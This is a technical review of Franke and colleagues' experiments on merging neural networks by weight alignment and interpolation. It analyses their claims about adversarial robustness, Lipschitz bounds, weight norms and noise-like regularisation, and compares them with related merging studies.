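Franke and colleagues attacked the unmerged networks and the merged networks from each stage with FGSM, which takes a single large step, and with DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary. They plotted mean accuracy against ε but didn't tabulate the values. The 95% confidence intervals are too narrow to see in the plots, so chance differences between seeds can't explain the pattern.

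The pattern is the same for both attacks. When ε is small, the unmerged networks are the most accurate, and accuracy falls with each stage of merging. All the curves meet at an ε of around 0.01. Beyond that the order reverses, and the networks merged from eight originals are the most accurate. The effect is already noticeable in networks merged from two originals.

Merging therefore improves robustness against these two attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean and weakly perturbed images. An unmerged network would be better for someone who expects only small perturbations.

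The strength of an attack with ε = 0.01 is unclear because Franke and colleagues state neither the attack's norm nor the scale of the inputs. If FGSM changed pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. But many researchers first divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.25. In that case, the same ε corresponds to only about 0.6/255, and the merged networks overtake the others under a much weaker attack.

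DeepFool adds another uncertainty because it has no built-in limit on the size of a perturbation. A natural way to draw its curve is to count an image as robust at ε if DeepFool needs a perturbation larger than ε to change the label. DeepFool perturbations are commonly measured in ℓ2, where an FGSM step of 0.01 on each of 3,072 values has a length of about 0.55. If the two plots use different norms, their curves cross at the same number only by coincidence.

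### Comparison with L1 and L2 regularisation

Franke and colleagues also trained networks with two standard penalties on large weights and tested them with the same attacks. L1 regularisation adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and L2 regularisation adds the sum of their squares. The networks with the L2 penalty were generally more robust than the merged ones. The networks merged from eight originals matched their robustness only at the far end of the range of ε. Franke and colleagues don't rank L1 against merging in their discussion.

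An L2 penalty needs one training run and almost no extra computation, whereas each network from the final stage needs eight training runs and seven alignments. Merging would still appeal to someone who already had eight trained networks and couldn't train another, but in this experiment it was a poor substitute for L2 regularisation.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because Franke and colleagues don't report how strong the penalties were. A weaker L2 penalty would move the curve closer to the unmerged networks' curve, and a stronger one might move the crossing beyond the tested range or lower the clean accuracy too far.

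Franke and colleagues also don't report merging the L2-regularised networks with each other. That test would show whether the two effects add up or whether merging does the same thing as the penalty. It might also produce more accurate merged networks. Ito and colleagues found that weakening weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty, spoiled their merges of very wide networks. They cite earlier work linking the same property of the weights to successful alignment. If Franke and colleagues trained their 1,600 networks without such a penalty, as the comparison suggests, those networks may be unusually hard to merge.

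### How much accuracy merging cost

Franke and colleagues conclude that merging acts as a sort of regularisation, and that the pairwise scheme keeps the loss of accuracy tolerable. They write that naive merging and MergeMany reduce accuracy so much that any gains in safety become "more or less irrelevant". They base this judgement on accuracy alone, because their robustness plots cover only the pairwise scheme and the two penalties. Attacking the naive merges as well would have shown whether alignment contributes to robustness or only preserves accuracy.

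Even with the pairwise scheme, accuracy fell much more than they had expected from *Git Re-Basin*. They could not reproduce its best-known result, a barrier of zero between independently trained networks, although they used a public reimplementation that several unaffiliated programmers had tested.

This failure is weaker evidence against *Git Re-Basin* than it appears, because Ainsworth and colleagues claimed a zero barrier only for networks on MNIST and very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the closest match to the 1,600 networks, they still found a positive barrier at the end of training. They suspected this architecture was too weak for the dataset.

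Ainsworth and colleagues define the barrier in terms of loss, while Franke and colleagues looked for a zero barrier in accuracy. A merged network can have a lower loss than the networks it combines and still make more mistakes, as happened when Ainsworth and colleagues merged five networks on MNIST.

Other attempts at the same result have had mixed success. Ainsworth and colleagues reported no barrier between ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the standard width. Ito and colleagues used weight matching on networks of that size, and their merged networks were on average 5.1 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints. They found no loss of accuracy for fully connected networks on MNIST at 16 times the standard width. Crisostomi and colleagues merged three ResNet-20 networks with their own method and found no barrier at 16 times the standard width.

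The matching algorithm is also partly random, because it visits the layers in random order. Crisostomi and colleagues found that this alone could change the accuracy of a merged network by up to 10%. The result of a single merge therefore depends partly on chance, but chance can't explain the average over hundreds of merges that Franke and colleagues report.

### Missing comparisons

The large sample makes the results precise for one small architecture on one dataset. The results don't show what happens in convolutional networks or transformers, or in very wide networks, where merging can approximate averaging the endpoints' predictions. Repeating the experiment at several widths would be especially useful. Accuracy losses shrink as networks get wider, and if the robustness gain shrank too, the two would probably have a common cause.

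The lower clean accuracy of the merged networks also complicates the comparison. One could stop training some unmerged networks early, once they match the merged ones' accuracy on clean images, and then attack both. Any remaining difference in robustness would not be due to a difference in clean accuracy.

Franke and colleagues did not use stronger attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack. These would probably lower every curve, but perhaps not equally. If the merged networks lost more accuracy than the unmerged ones, the curves would cross at a larger ε or not at all. But unmerged networks are often overconfident, which can mask their gradients and make them look more robust to FGSM than they are. In that case, a stronger attack would increase the measured advantage of merging.

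A uniform change in the scale of a network's scores cannot explain the gain measured with DeepFool, because such a change doesn't affect DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose merging only multiplied all the scores by 0.1. For an image where the correct class leads by 1.5 and the lead shrinks by 3 per unit of perturbation, DeepFool would estimate a distance of 1.5/3 = 0.5 before merging and 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 after.

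**Adversarial training.** Comparing the merged network with one of the same shape trained on attacked images would show whether the gain from merging is large or small. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of the larger network that Teymourian and colleagues tested from zero to 47% under AutoAttack, but it can fail on small networks. If it failed on these, merging would look better by comparison, at least for networks of this size.

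**Shrinking activations.** Variance collapse gets worse as the number of merged networks grows. If n matched units have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation, their average keeps this share of the variance:

(1 + (n − 1)·corr) / n

At the typical correlation of 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues measured, the first layer keeps 70% of its variance when two networks are merged, 55% with four and 47.5% with eight. This shrinkage could explain why Franke and colleagues found that robustness to strong attacks rises with every stage.

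Shrinking the scores uniformly would not make a network more robust, as the DeepFool example shows. But the biases are constants, so they don't shrink when activations vary less, and they gain influence relative to the input. For example, a network that outputs 4x + 1 and assigns the class by the sign of the result has its decision boundary at x = −0.25. If the part that depends on the input shrinks to a quarter, the output becomes x + 1 and the boundary moves to −1. An input at x = 0.5 is now 1.5 from the boundary instead of 0.75, so a perturbation must be twice as large to change its class. But every input between −1 and −0.25 has changed class, and these are now errors if the original network classified them correctly.

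Using REPAIR to restore the variance of the merged networks' units, then attacking the networks again, would provide the missing control. If the advantage at large ε disappeared while clean accuracy rose, shrinkage was the cause. If the advantage survived, averaging must have made the learned function more robust in some other way.

Franke and colleagues attribute the robustness to the interpolation step, which they liken to adding a limited amount of noise to the weights, but they did not compare it with actual noise. A direct test would move one trained network's weights in a random direction, by the same distance as merging moves them. If the resulting network were as accurate and robust as the merged one, merging with other trained networks would have no advantage over adding noise. If it were worse, the direction towards another trained network would matter as well as the distance.

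## What smaller weights and a lower Lipschitz bound prove

Franke and colleagues looked for an explanation of the robustness they had measured, and found that the total size of the weights and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant both fell at every stage of merging. They take the fall in the Lipschitz bound as a sign that merged networks resist perturbations better.

Smaller weights and a lower Lipschitz bound are weak evidence that an interpolated network is more robust. Averaging shrinks weights whether or not it improves robustness, and a smaller Lipschitz constant makes a network more robust only if its margins shrink proportionally less.

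### Why averaging shrinks the weights

The measure of weight size is the sum of the Frobenius norms of the layers' weight matrices and the Euclidean lengths of their bias vectors. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix written as a single vector.

Take two such lists, a and b, both of length n, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared length of their average is

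|(a + b)/2|² = (n² + n² + 2cn²)/4 = n²(1 + c)/2

so the average has length n·√((1 + c)/2). This is less than n unless the two lists are identical.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cosine c is 0.4 in every layer. Averaging two networks then leaves each layer with √0.7, or about 84%, of its original length, and a Lipschitz bound that multiplies the norms of four layers falls to 0.7², or 49%, of its old value. If every pair among four networks has this cosine, a layer of their average keeps 74% of its length, and with eight networks it keeps 69%. The length therefore drops by about 16, 10 and 5 percentage points as the number of networks doubles from one to eight. Franke and colleagues saw an almost linear fall, so their later merges probably joined networks that were less alike than this example assumes.

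Weight matching raises the inner product of the two lists, and therefore c, so well-aligned weights shrink less when merged. Unrelated weights should have a cosine near zero, so a naive merge would keep only 71% of each layer's length, and the four-layer bound would fall to 25%. Naive merges would therefore look like the most robust networks if judged by weight norms or by this bound, even though Franke and colleagues dismiss them as too inaccurate to be useful.

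### Scaling a network without changing its decisions

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number s also multiplies its output by s. In a four-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by s therefore multiplies every score by s⁴. If s is 0.84, the Lipschitz constant falls to about half, as the bound did in the example above. But the highest score for each input is still the highest, so no prediction changes, and every perturbation that caused a misclassification before still causes one.

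Franke and colleagues' networks do have biases. The same scaling works if one multiplies the first layer's biases by s, the second layer's by s², and so on. Averaging doesn't shrink biases in this pattern, so a real merge also moves the boundaries. That might help, but the fall in the Lipschitz bound can't show that it does.

The summed weight norm is even less informative, because it can change while the network's function stays the same. In a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the output. But if both layers had a norm of 10, the sum of their norms rises from 20 to 101.

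Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. They also gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, and trained a network whose constant could not exceed 1 to fit those labels with 99.96% accuracy. Fitting random labels takes an extremely intricate decision boundary. A low Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the scores change, but it doesn't limit the shape of the boundary.

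### Comparing the margin with the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant becomes informative once one sets it against the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that no perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can change a correct label if

margin ≥ √2 · L · ε

where L is the Lipschitz constant or any upper bound on it. A perturbation of size ε moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L·ε. The margin closes fastest when the correct score falls and a rival rises by the same amount. If each moves by 1, the list has moved √2 and the margin has closed by 2, which is where the factor √2 comes from.

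For example, an image with a margin of 2 in a network with L = 5 is safe from perturbations up to 2/(5√2), or about 0.28. Scaling all the scores to 49% of their original values reduces the margin to 0.98 and L to 2.45, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.28.

The factor depends on the norms and varies between papers. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) uses margin/(2L) as the guaranteed distance. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) gives a condition for ℓ∞ attacks that requires a margin of only Lε/2. This looks like a misprint, because two scores can each move by Lε in opposite directions, so the margin must exceed 2Lε.

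A network's gradient can be misleading without its margin, as measurements by Finlay and colleagues show. They trained one 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, both without any defence, and recorded the largest gradient of each network's outputs on test images. It was 13.70 for CIFAR-10 and 1.89 for CIFAR-100. Yet the CIFAR-100 network was easier to fool. The median ℓ2 perturbation needed for an error was about 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CIFAR-100. This is partly because the CIFAR-100 network already misclassified more than a fifth of the clean images. Smaller margins probably explain much of the rest.

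### Which attacks depend on scale

Scaling the scores doesn't affect DeepFool, but it can affect FGSM when there are more than two classes. Write z for the scores, p for the probabilities computed from them and y for the correct class. The gradient that Croce and Hein give for the usual loss can be rearranged as

Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over every class i other than y

Each term in the gradient points towards one rival class and is weighted by that class's probability. With two classes there is only one term, so scaling changes the gradient's length but not the signs of its components, and FGSM takes the same step as before. Scaling does change the mix of directions when there are three classes.

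Suppose the correct class scores 4 and two wrong classes score 3 and 0. The first wrong class is about 20 times as probable as the second, so the attack pushes the input almost entirely towards the first. Multiplying all the scores by 0.49 reduces that ratio to about 4.3. The second wrong class now has nearly a fifth of the wrong classes' combined weight in the gradient, which may flip the signs of some pixel changes in its favour. FGSM can then miss an error it would have found before, although the decision boundary hasn't moved.

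Scaling down can also strengthen an attack by undoing gradient masking. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one defended CIFAR-10 network by constants of up to 1,000, PGD found many of the errors it had previously missed. The FGSM curves for merged networks could therefore be too high or too low compared with those for unmerged networks.

One remedy is the loss Croce and Hein designed for one of the attacks in AutoAttack. For a correctly classified image, it divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any factor common to all the scores cancels. Attacking merged and unmerged networks with this loss would keep differences in the scale of their scores from affecting the comparison.

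### How loose the upper bounds are

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers usually compute an upper bound instead. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives the standard bound, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.

The product is often far too high because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. The bound can therefore fall while the true constant rises. Each network in the example below has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, and each hidden unit connects one input to one output.

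| | Weights into units 1 and 2 | Weights out of units 1 and 2 | Product bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0.25 | 0.25, 4 | 16 | 1 |
| B | 0.25, 4 | 4, 0.25 | 16 | 1 |
| Average | 2.125, 2.125 | 2.125, 2.125 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A and B both return any non-negative input unchanged, and weight matching would leave their units in place. Averaging them lowers every layer's norm by a quarter and cuts the Lipschitz bound from 16 to about 4.5, but it makes the outputs 4.5 times as sensitive to the inputs as they were in A and B. The weights are contrived, but the example shows that a lower bound doesn't prove a function is smoother.

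In deep networks, the product bound is far larger than measured values. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared it with the largest gradient found on real images, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a small two-dimensional problem, where they could search the whole input space, the lower bound was 136, the upper bound 389 and the estimated true value 144.

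Trends in the upper bound can also mislead. In Khromov and Singh's very wide fully connected network, the upper bound grew tenfold during training, while the largest measured gradient grew fortyfold. In a narrower network, the two grew by nearly the same factor.

Franke and colleagues used a tighter method from *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021). It bounds a local Lipschitz constant, which covers only perturbations of limited size around one chosen input. Many ReLUs stay off throughout such a region, and the method leaves them out. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude below the global product. But the method still multiplies one bound per layer, so shrinking the weights lowers its result much as it lowers the global product. Franke and colleagues don't say which inputs or what size of region they used.

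### When smaller norms accompany robustness

In some comparisons, networks with lower bounds are also more robust. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam and RMSProp adjust the step size for each weight separately. Clean accuracy was similar for all three. The table gives the product bound for four of the datasets, followed by accuracy averaged over random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

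| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8; 78.0% | 5.8; 65.6% | 6.2; 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8; 63.2% | 28.7; 57.7% | 37.8; 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4; 55.7% | 41.9; 45.3% | 41.7; 47.6% |
| SVHN | 22.7; 69.1% | 30.5; 65.6% | 28.3; 65.4% |

SGD had the lowest Lipschitz bound and the highest robust accuracy on all seven datasets. But the size of the difference in bounds is a poor guide to the difference in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% higher than SGD's, yet its robust accuracy was ten points lower. On SVHN, Adam's bound was 34% higher, and its robust accuracy was less than four points lower. Without the margins, one also can't tell how much of each difference in bounds is just a difference in scale.

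Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect the link, and it suggests a way in which averaging could really help. Consider a linear model with weights w that fits its data perfectly. If an attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance ε, the expected loss under attack (half the squared error) is

(ε²/2) · |w|²

Here a smaller norm does mean more robustness, because the perfect fit fixes the size of the outputs and rules out the scaling trick.

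Suppose a linear model has two inputs, the second input is always zero in the data, and the correct output is twice the first input. The weights (2, 3) and (2, −3) both fit perfectly, but the nonzero second weight lets an attacker change the output by changing the second input. Averaging the two models gives (2, 0), which fits just as well and reduces the loss under an attack of size ε from 6.5ε² to 2ε².

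Ma and colleagues prove that in linear models, ordinary gradient descent leaves such useless weights at their random starting values. Averaging independently trained linear models would therefore shrink these weights, and averaging eight would reduce their squared size to an eighth on average. Photographs also contain nearly unused directions. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from training images, mostly fine detail, and the networks still classified the original test images well.

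Whether this happens in merged deep networks is an open question. Averaging would have to preserve the useful weights while cancelling the useless ones, and imperfect alignment interferes with both. The loss of accuracy that Franke and colleagues reported suggests that averaging removed much of the useful part. One could test for the effect by adding high-frequency noise to test images, as Ma and colleagues did when comparing training algorithms, and checking whether merged networks lose less accuracy than their endpoints.

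Finlay and colleagues provide firmer evidence linking robustness to measured gradients than there is for upper bounds. Their CIFAR-10 networks all had a clean error of about 4%. The undefended network had a largest gradient of 13.70 and a median adversarial distance of 0.09. Adversarial training with ℓ2 steps lowered the gradient to 5.22 and raised the distance to 0.30. Adding a penalty on the largest gradient and an extra layer that limits the scores gave 1.32 and 0.56. Product bounds for the same networks ranged from 10¹² to 10²³ across the architectures studied, far too high for a useful guarantee.

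Small weights don't even ensure a small Lipschitz constant once the outputs have to reach a fixed size. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks with k hidden units that fit n randomly labelled points, with target outputs of +1 and −1. If A limits the length of the list of output weights and B limits the length of each unit's incoming weights, then with high probability

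L ≥ (0.007 / AB) · √(n/k)

Tighter limits on the weights raise this minimum. The labels of real photographs are easier to fit than random labels, so the formula doesn't give a minimum for CIFAR-10 classifiers. But it shows why a norm is hard to interpret without knowing how well the network fits its data.

### Measuring the margin against the local slope

The most informative number for each image is its margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between the correct class and its rival. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared such ratios with the distance at which DeepFool succeeds. In a small network without special training, the ratio based on their upper bound was about 80 times smaller than that distance. When they used an estimate of the local constant instead, the ratio was only 1.82 times smaller. They estimated that constant from the largest gradients they found, so the second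 ratio is an estimate of robustness and not a guarantee.

Published measurements of this ratio for averaged networks are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Franke and colleagues report neither margins nor input gradients. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on language models with weights stored at very low precision, recommends the average length of the input gradient as a practical estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh warn that this average can be far below the maximum and can't support claims about the constant on its own. For merged networks, either the average or the maximum would also need to be reported with the margins.

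The test would cover the original networks, their merges, and the same merges after REPAIR has rescaled their activations. It should include every test image, because keeping only the correctly classified ones would favor the merged networks, whose lower accuracy would leave them with easier images. Béthune and colleagues handle this in their robustness measure by counting a misclassified image's distance as negative. The same happens automatically here because a misclassified image has a negative margin. These measurements take little compute for small CIFAR-10 classifiers but a lot for ImageNet, where Khromov and Singh estimate that a full pass takes about as much as training the network.

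If the ratio is no higher in the merged networks than in the originals, the lower Lipschitz bound reflects little more than smaller scores. If the ratio is higher, and stays higher after REPAIR, that would be good evidence that averaging makes the learned function smoother relative to its margins.

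## Whether another trained network acts like random noise

Franke and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect that merging makes networks more robust. Their argument has two premises:

1. Noise on a network's weights encourages it to learn a smoother function.
2. Interpolating towards another trained network disturbs the weights much as noise would.

They conclude that interpolation makes the learned function smoother too. They add that after alignment both networks lie in the same low-loss region, so the disturbance shouldn't hurt accuracy much.

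The first premise holds for noise added during training, with some exceptions, but not for a single change to the weights after training. The second premise conflicts with experiments in which moving the weights towards another trained network affected accuracy differently from moving them in a random direction.

### Noise during training

The first premise rests on work from the 1990s. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) derived what a network minimises when noise is added to its inputs, outputs, weights or weight updates during training. Input noise encourages the output to be a smooth function of the input, whereas weight noise encourages it to be a smooth function of the weights. In An's simulations, input noise improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, while weight noise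 helped only in classification.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows how input noise penalises sensitivity. Take a network with one input x, output y and target t, and add noise ξ to the input, with mean zero and a small variance η². To second order, the output becomes

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of y with respect to x. Putting this into the squared error ½(y − t)² and averaging over the noise gives

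½(y − t)² + ½η²[(y′)² + (y − t)y″]

The terms in ξ cancel because the noise has zero mean. Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ before the last term, but this doesn't affect the result. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output for each input is close to the average target, so the last term averages to nearly zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus ½η²(y′)², which penalizes steep slopes.

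For example, suppose the correct output is 2x, the average of x² is 1, and the network outputs wx. Training without noise gives w = 2. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the inputs gives w = 2/1.25 = 1.6, a flatter line that fits the clean data less well.

Weight noise, by contrast, doesn't always make the function smoother. If every weight of a linear model w·x has independent noise of variance σ², the expected error rises by ½σ²|x|². This amount doesn't depend on w, so training finds the same weights as it would without noise.

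In a network with hidden layers, weight noise can affect smoothness in the input indirectly. Let W be the weights into the first layer, and let δ list how strongly the output depends on each sum that the layer computes. The output's gradient with respect to W has length |δ|·|x|. Its gradient with respect to x is Wᵀδ, whose length is at most ‖W‖·|δ|, where ‖W‖ is the layer's spectral norm. Therefore

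sensitivity to the input ≤ (‖W‖ / |x|) · sensitivity to the first layer's weights

Training that lowers the sensitivity to these weights also lowers this upper limit on the sensitivity to the input, provided that W doesn't grow to compensate.

Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, found such a benefit in practice. They trained small networks to recognise eyes in photographs of faces, adding noise to each weight in proportion to its size. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with noise of up to 40%. Networks trained with weight noise to recognise letters were also less affected by random noise on their inputs. Murray and Edwards explain that weight noise favours hidden units that are firmly on or off, because small changes in the input then seldom affect them. This explanation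 applies only partly to Franke and colleagues' networks, because their ReLU units are flat only when off, while the S-shaped units that Murray and Edwards used are flat at both ends.

### A single change after training

In all these experiments, training continues while the noise is present, and the weights adjust to reduce the damage. Interpolation happens after training, so the weights can't adjust to it. In the example with one slope, adding noise of ±0.1 to the trained weight gives 1.9 or 2.1, so the function is as likely to become steeper as flatter.

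A single change after training can have the same effect as noise during training, but only if it is the right change. Bishop derives it for small noise:

Δw = −η² H⁻¹ ∇S

Here S is half the average squared slope of the output with respect to the input, ∇S is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The formula lowers the network's sensitivity while accounting for how much each change harms the fit. In the one-slope example it gives a change of −0.5, close to the −0.4 that training with noise produces. A random change does not tend to point in this direction. The change from the first trained network to a second might point partly in this direction, and in small networks one could check by measuring the angle between the two directions.

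The fall in weight norms that Franke and colleagues measured also counts against their comparison with noise, although they took it as support for the argument. Noise added after training would normally increase the norm, because a random displacement in a large network is nearly at right angles to the existing weights. In the earlier illustration with a cosine of 0.4, merging two networks reduces the norm to 84% of its original value, while a random displacement of the same size would increase it to about 114%.

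Interpolation doesn't necessarily have a lasting regularising effect when training continues, either. Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick (2024), in *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains*, trained copies of a network with different random variations in training and interpolated between them. The interpolated networks could perform much better than the originals, but when training resumed, their performance stopped improving or got worse. Almost all the gains and losses were on the harder training examples.

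### Moving a tenth of the way

*BUMP*, the study by Kiss and colleagues that found small accuracy peaks near the endpoints, compared interpolation with random displacement. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, formed 50 pairs and aligned each pair by weight matching. They then moved each network a short way towards its partner. They chose λ using the training data, setting it to 0.1 at 16 times the standard width and to smaller values for the narrower networks.

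They ran three controls. The first left the partner unaligned. The second replaced it with a random point at the same distance from the first network. The third used the aligned partner but reflected each of its weights, with probability one half, to the opposite side of the corresponding weight in the first network. For example, if a weight was 3 in the first network and 5 in the partner, reflection would change the 5 to 1. Each weight then moves as far as it would in real interpolation, but about half of them move in the opposite direction.

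The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Width | Aligned partner | Unaligned partner | Random direction | Reflected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 8× | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| 16× | +0.18 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

A gain of 0.18 points is only 18 of the 10,000 test images, but it is too consistent across pairs to be chance. A random displacement of the same length made almost no difference. Moving the whole distance in a random direction changed accuracy only slightly, but accuracy dropped sharply when Kiss and colleagues extended the line to five times that distance.

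Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, found a similar contrast within a single training run. Moving away from the final weights of an ordinary CIFAR-100 run raised the test error in all ten random directions they tried. Moving to an average of weights from different points in training lowered it by about 1.5 points. They attribute this improvement partly to the average lying in a flatter region of the loss.

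Alignment matters more in some networks than in others. On CIFAR-100, the widest ResNet-20 networks gained 0.32 points when moved towards an aligned partner and lost 0.01 when moved towards an unaligned one. But in a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at 16 times the standard width, the gain was 0.054 points with an aligned partner and 0.050 with an unaligned one. At 8 times the standard width, the unaligned partner gave the larger gain. The partners' shares in those tests were only 0.015 and 0.01, so the networks barely moved.

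Noise on the scores doesn't explain the gain either. The scores of a slightly interpolated network are nearly a constant multiple of the original's, and a constant multiple can't change the labels. Kiss and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line between the two sets of scores, added random noise with the same spread as the remaining differences, and classified the test images from these synthetic scores. At the largest width, accuracy fell by 0.02 points, or by 0.09 points when the amount of noise varied with the size of the score.

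The interpolated network mostly kept the original network's labels and didn't simply copy its partner's. At the largest width, it gave the same label as the original on about 9,880 of the 10,000 test images. On 111 of the others, it gave the label the original had ranked second. It corrected about 60 errors and introduced about 40. The partner was right on 41 of the 60 corrected images, but an unrelated third network was right on 39 of them.

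Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner sharpens the original network's decisions through an "informed" regularisation, without passing on particular labels. Interpolation may do this by shrinking the weights on which two aligned networks disagree and keeping those on which they agree. If the disagreements are mostly accidents of training, removing some of them should help. A random direction contains no information about which weights to keep.

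This would fit with two other results. The gain at the largest width was 0.73 points after 60 of the 250 passes through the training data, when the weights had probably settled less. It was about 1.5 points after Kiss and colleagues set the smallest 95% of the weights to zero, which had lowered accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%. Related work suggests that the region between two aligned networks is unusually good. *Mode Combinability* (Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues, 2024) gave each weight its own mixing share instead of using one λ, and found low loss across broad regions. Reflection, by contrast, puts about half the weights on the far side of the original network.

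None of these experiments included adversarial attacks. Kiss and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well a network's probabilities match how often it is right. Their results show that another trained network doesn't act like random noise on clean images, but the robustness of the networks near the endpoints is unknown.

### An approximate average of predictions

A different explanation for the benefits of interpolation is that averaging weights approximates averaging predictions. Averaging predictions is a well-established way to improve accuracy, because networks often make different mistakes.

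Let f(w) be one of a network's scores for a fixed input, as a function of its weights w. Write D = B − A for the difference between two networks' weights, and G for the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. Expanding f around the interpolated weights w_λ = (1 − λ)A + λB gives

(1 − λ)f(A) + λf(B) − f(w_λ) ≈ ½λ(1 − λ) · DᵀGD

The gap has no first-order term. A is a distance λ|D| from the interpolated weights and B is (1 − λ)|D| away in the opposite direction, so their first-order effects cancel when weighted by their shares. The gap is therefore proportional to the square of the distance between the networks, whereas the difference between their predictions is generally proportional to the distance itself. If the networks are close enough, the gap is negligible.

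The two-weight example from the first section illustrates the condition. The networks with weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) both output 4x, while their average outputs 6.25x, so the gap at x = 1 is 2.25. Networks with weights (2.4, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4) are 15 times closer together. Both output 6.24x and their average also outputs 6.25x, so the gap at x = 1 is 0.01, which is 225 times smaller.

Izmailov and colleagues derived this result for equal shares and checked it on networks from a single training run. Consecutive networks in the run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, while the network with averaged weights agreed with the averaged predictions on 95.3%. *Rewarded soups* (2023) extends the result to unequal shares, which it uses to mix language models trained for different goals.

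Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out a conflict in the closeness condition. For M networks with similar average behaviour, they write the expected squared error of the weight average as

bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + a term for distance

The covariance measures how much the networks' errors coincide. Averaging two networks halves the variance if their errors are unrelated, but doesn't reduce it if their errors are identical. However, networks that make different errors also tend to have weights further apart, which makes the approximation worse. Ramé and colleagues found that the approximation still held in practice for networks fine-tuned separately from the same starting point with moderately different settings.

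Independently trained networks are much further apart. At a cosine of 0.4, the distance between two aligned networks is about 1.1 times the length of either one's weight vector, so there is little reason to trust a local expansion. The very wide networks that Ito and colleagues merged are an exception, because averaging their weights gives the average of their predictions, apart from scale.

Kiss and colleagues tested the approximation with their aligned ResNet-20 networks. For each method, they chose the mixing share on part of the test images and measured accuracy on the rest. For the last row, they first interpolated the weights, then mixed the resulting network's scores with the second network's.

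| | After 60 passes | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Mixed weights | 91.3% | 95.2% |
| Mixed scores | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Both | 92.6% | 95.8% |

In fully trained networks, mixing weights gave about a quarter of the gain that mixing scores did, compared with more than half after 60 passes of training. After full training, combining the two methods beat mixing scores alone by 0.06 points, so weight mixing may contribute something that score mixing doesn't.

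They also compared the directions in which mixing weights and mixing scores moved the scores. Mixing scores moves them in a straight line from the first network's scores to the second's. Near the first network, the angle between this line and the movement from mixing weights was large. It would have been zero if both methods moved the scores in the same direction.

Part of this angle could be harmless. If interpolation slightly shrinks all the first network's scores, they move in a different direction without changing any label. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the original scores before measuring the angle would remove this effect. A small λ doesn't guarantee a small angle. As λ approaches zero, the gap in the expansion and the movement from mixing scores, λ(f(B) − f(A)), both shrink in proportion to λ, so their ratio stays the same. The two kinds of mixture can therefore have similar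 accuracy near an endpoint, as they did here, even though their scores are moving in different directions.

### Gains near the endpoints, losses at the midpoint

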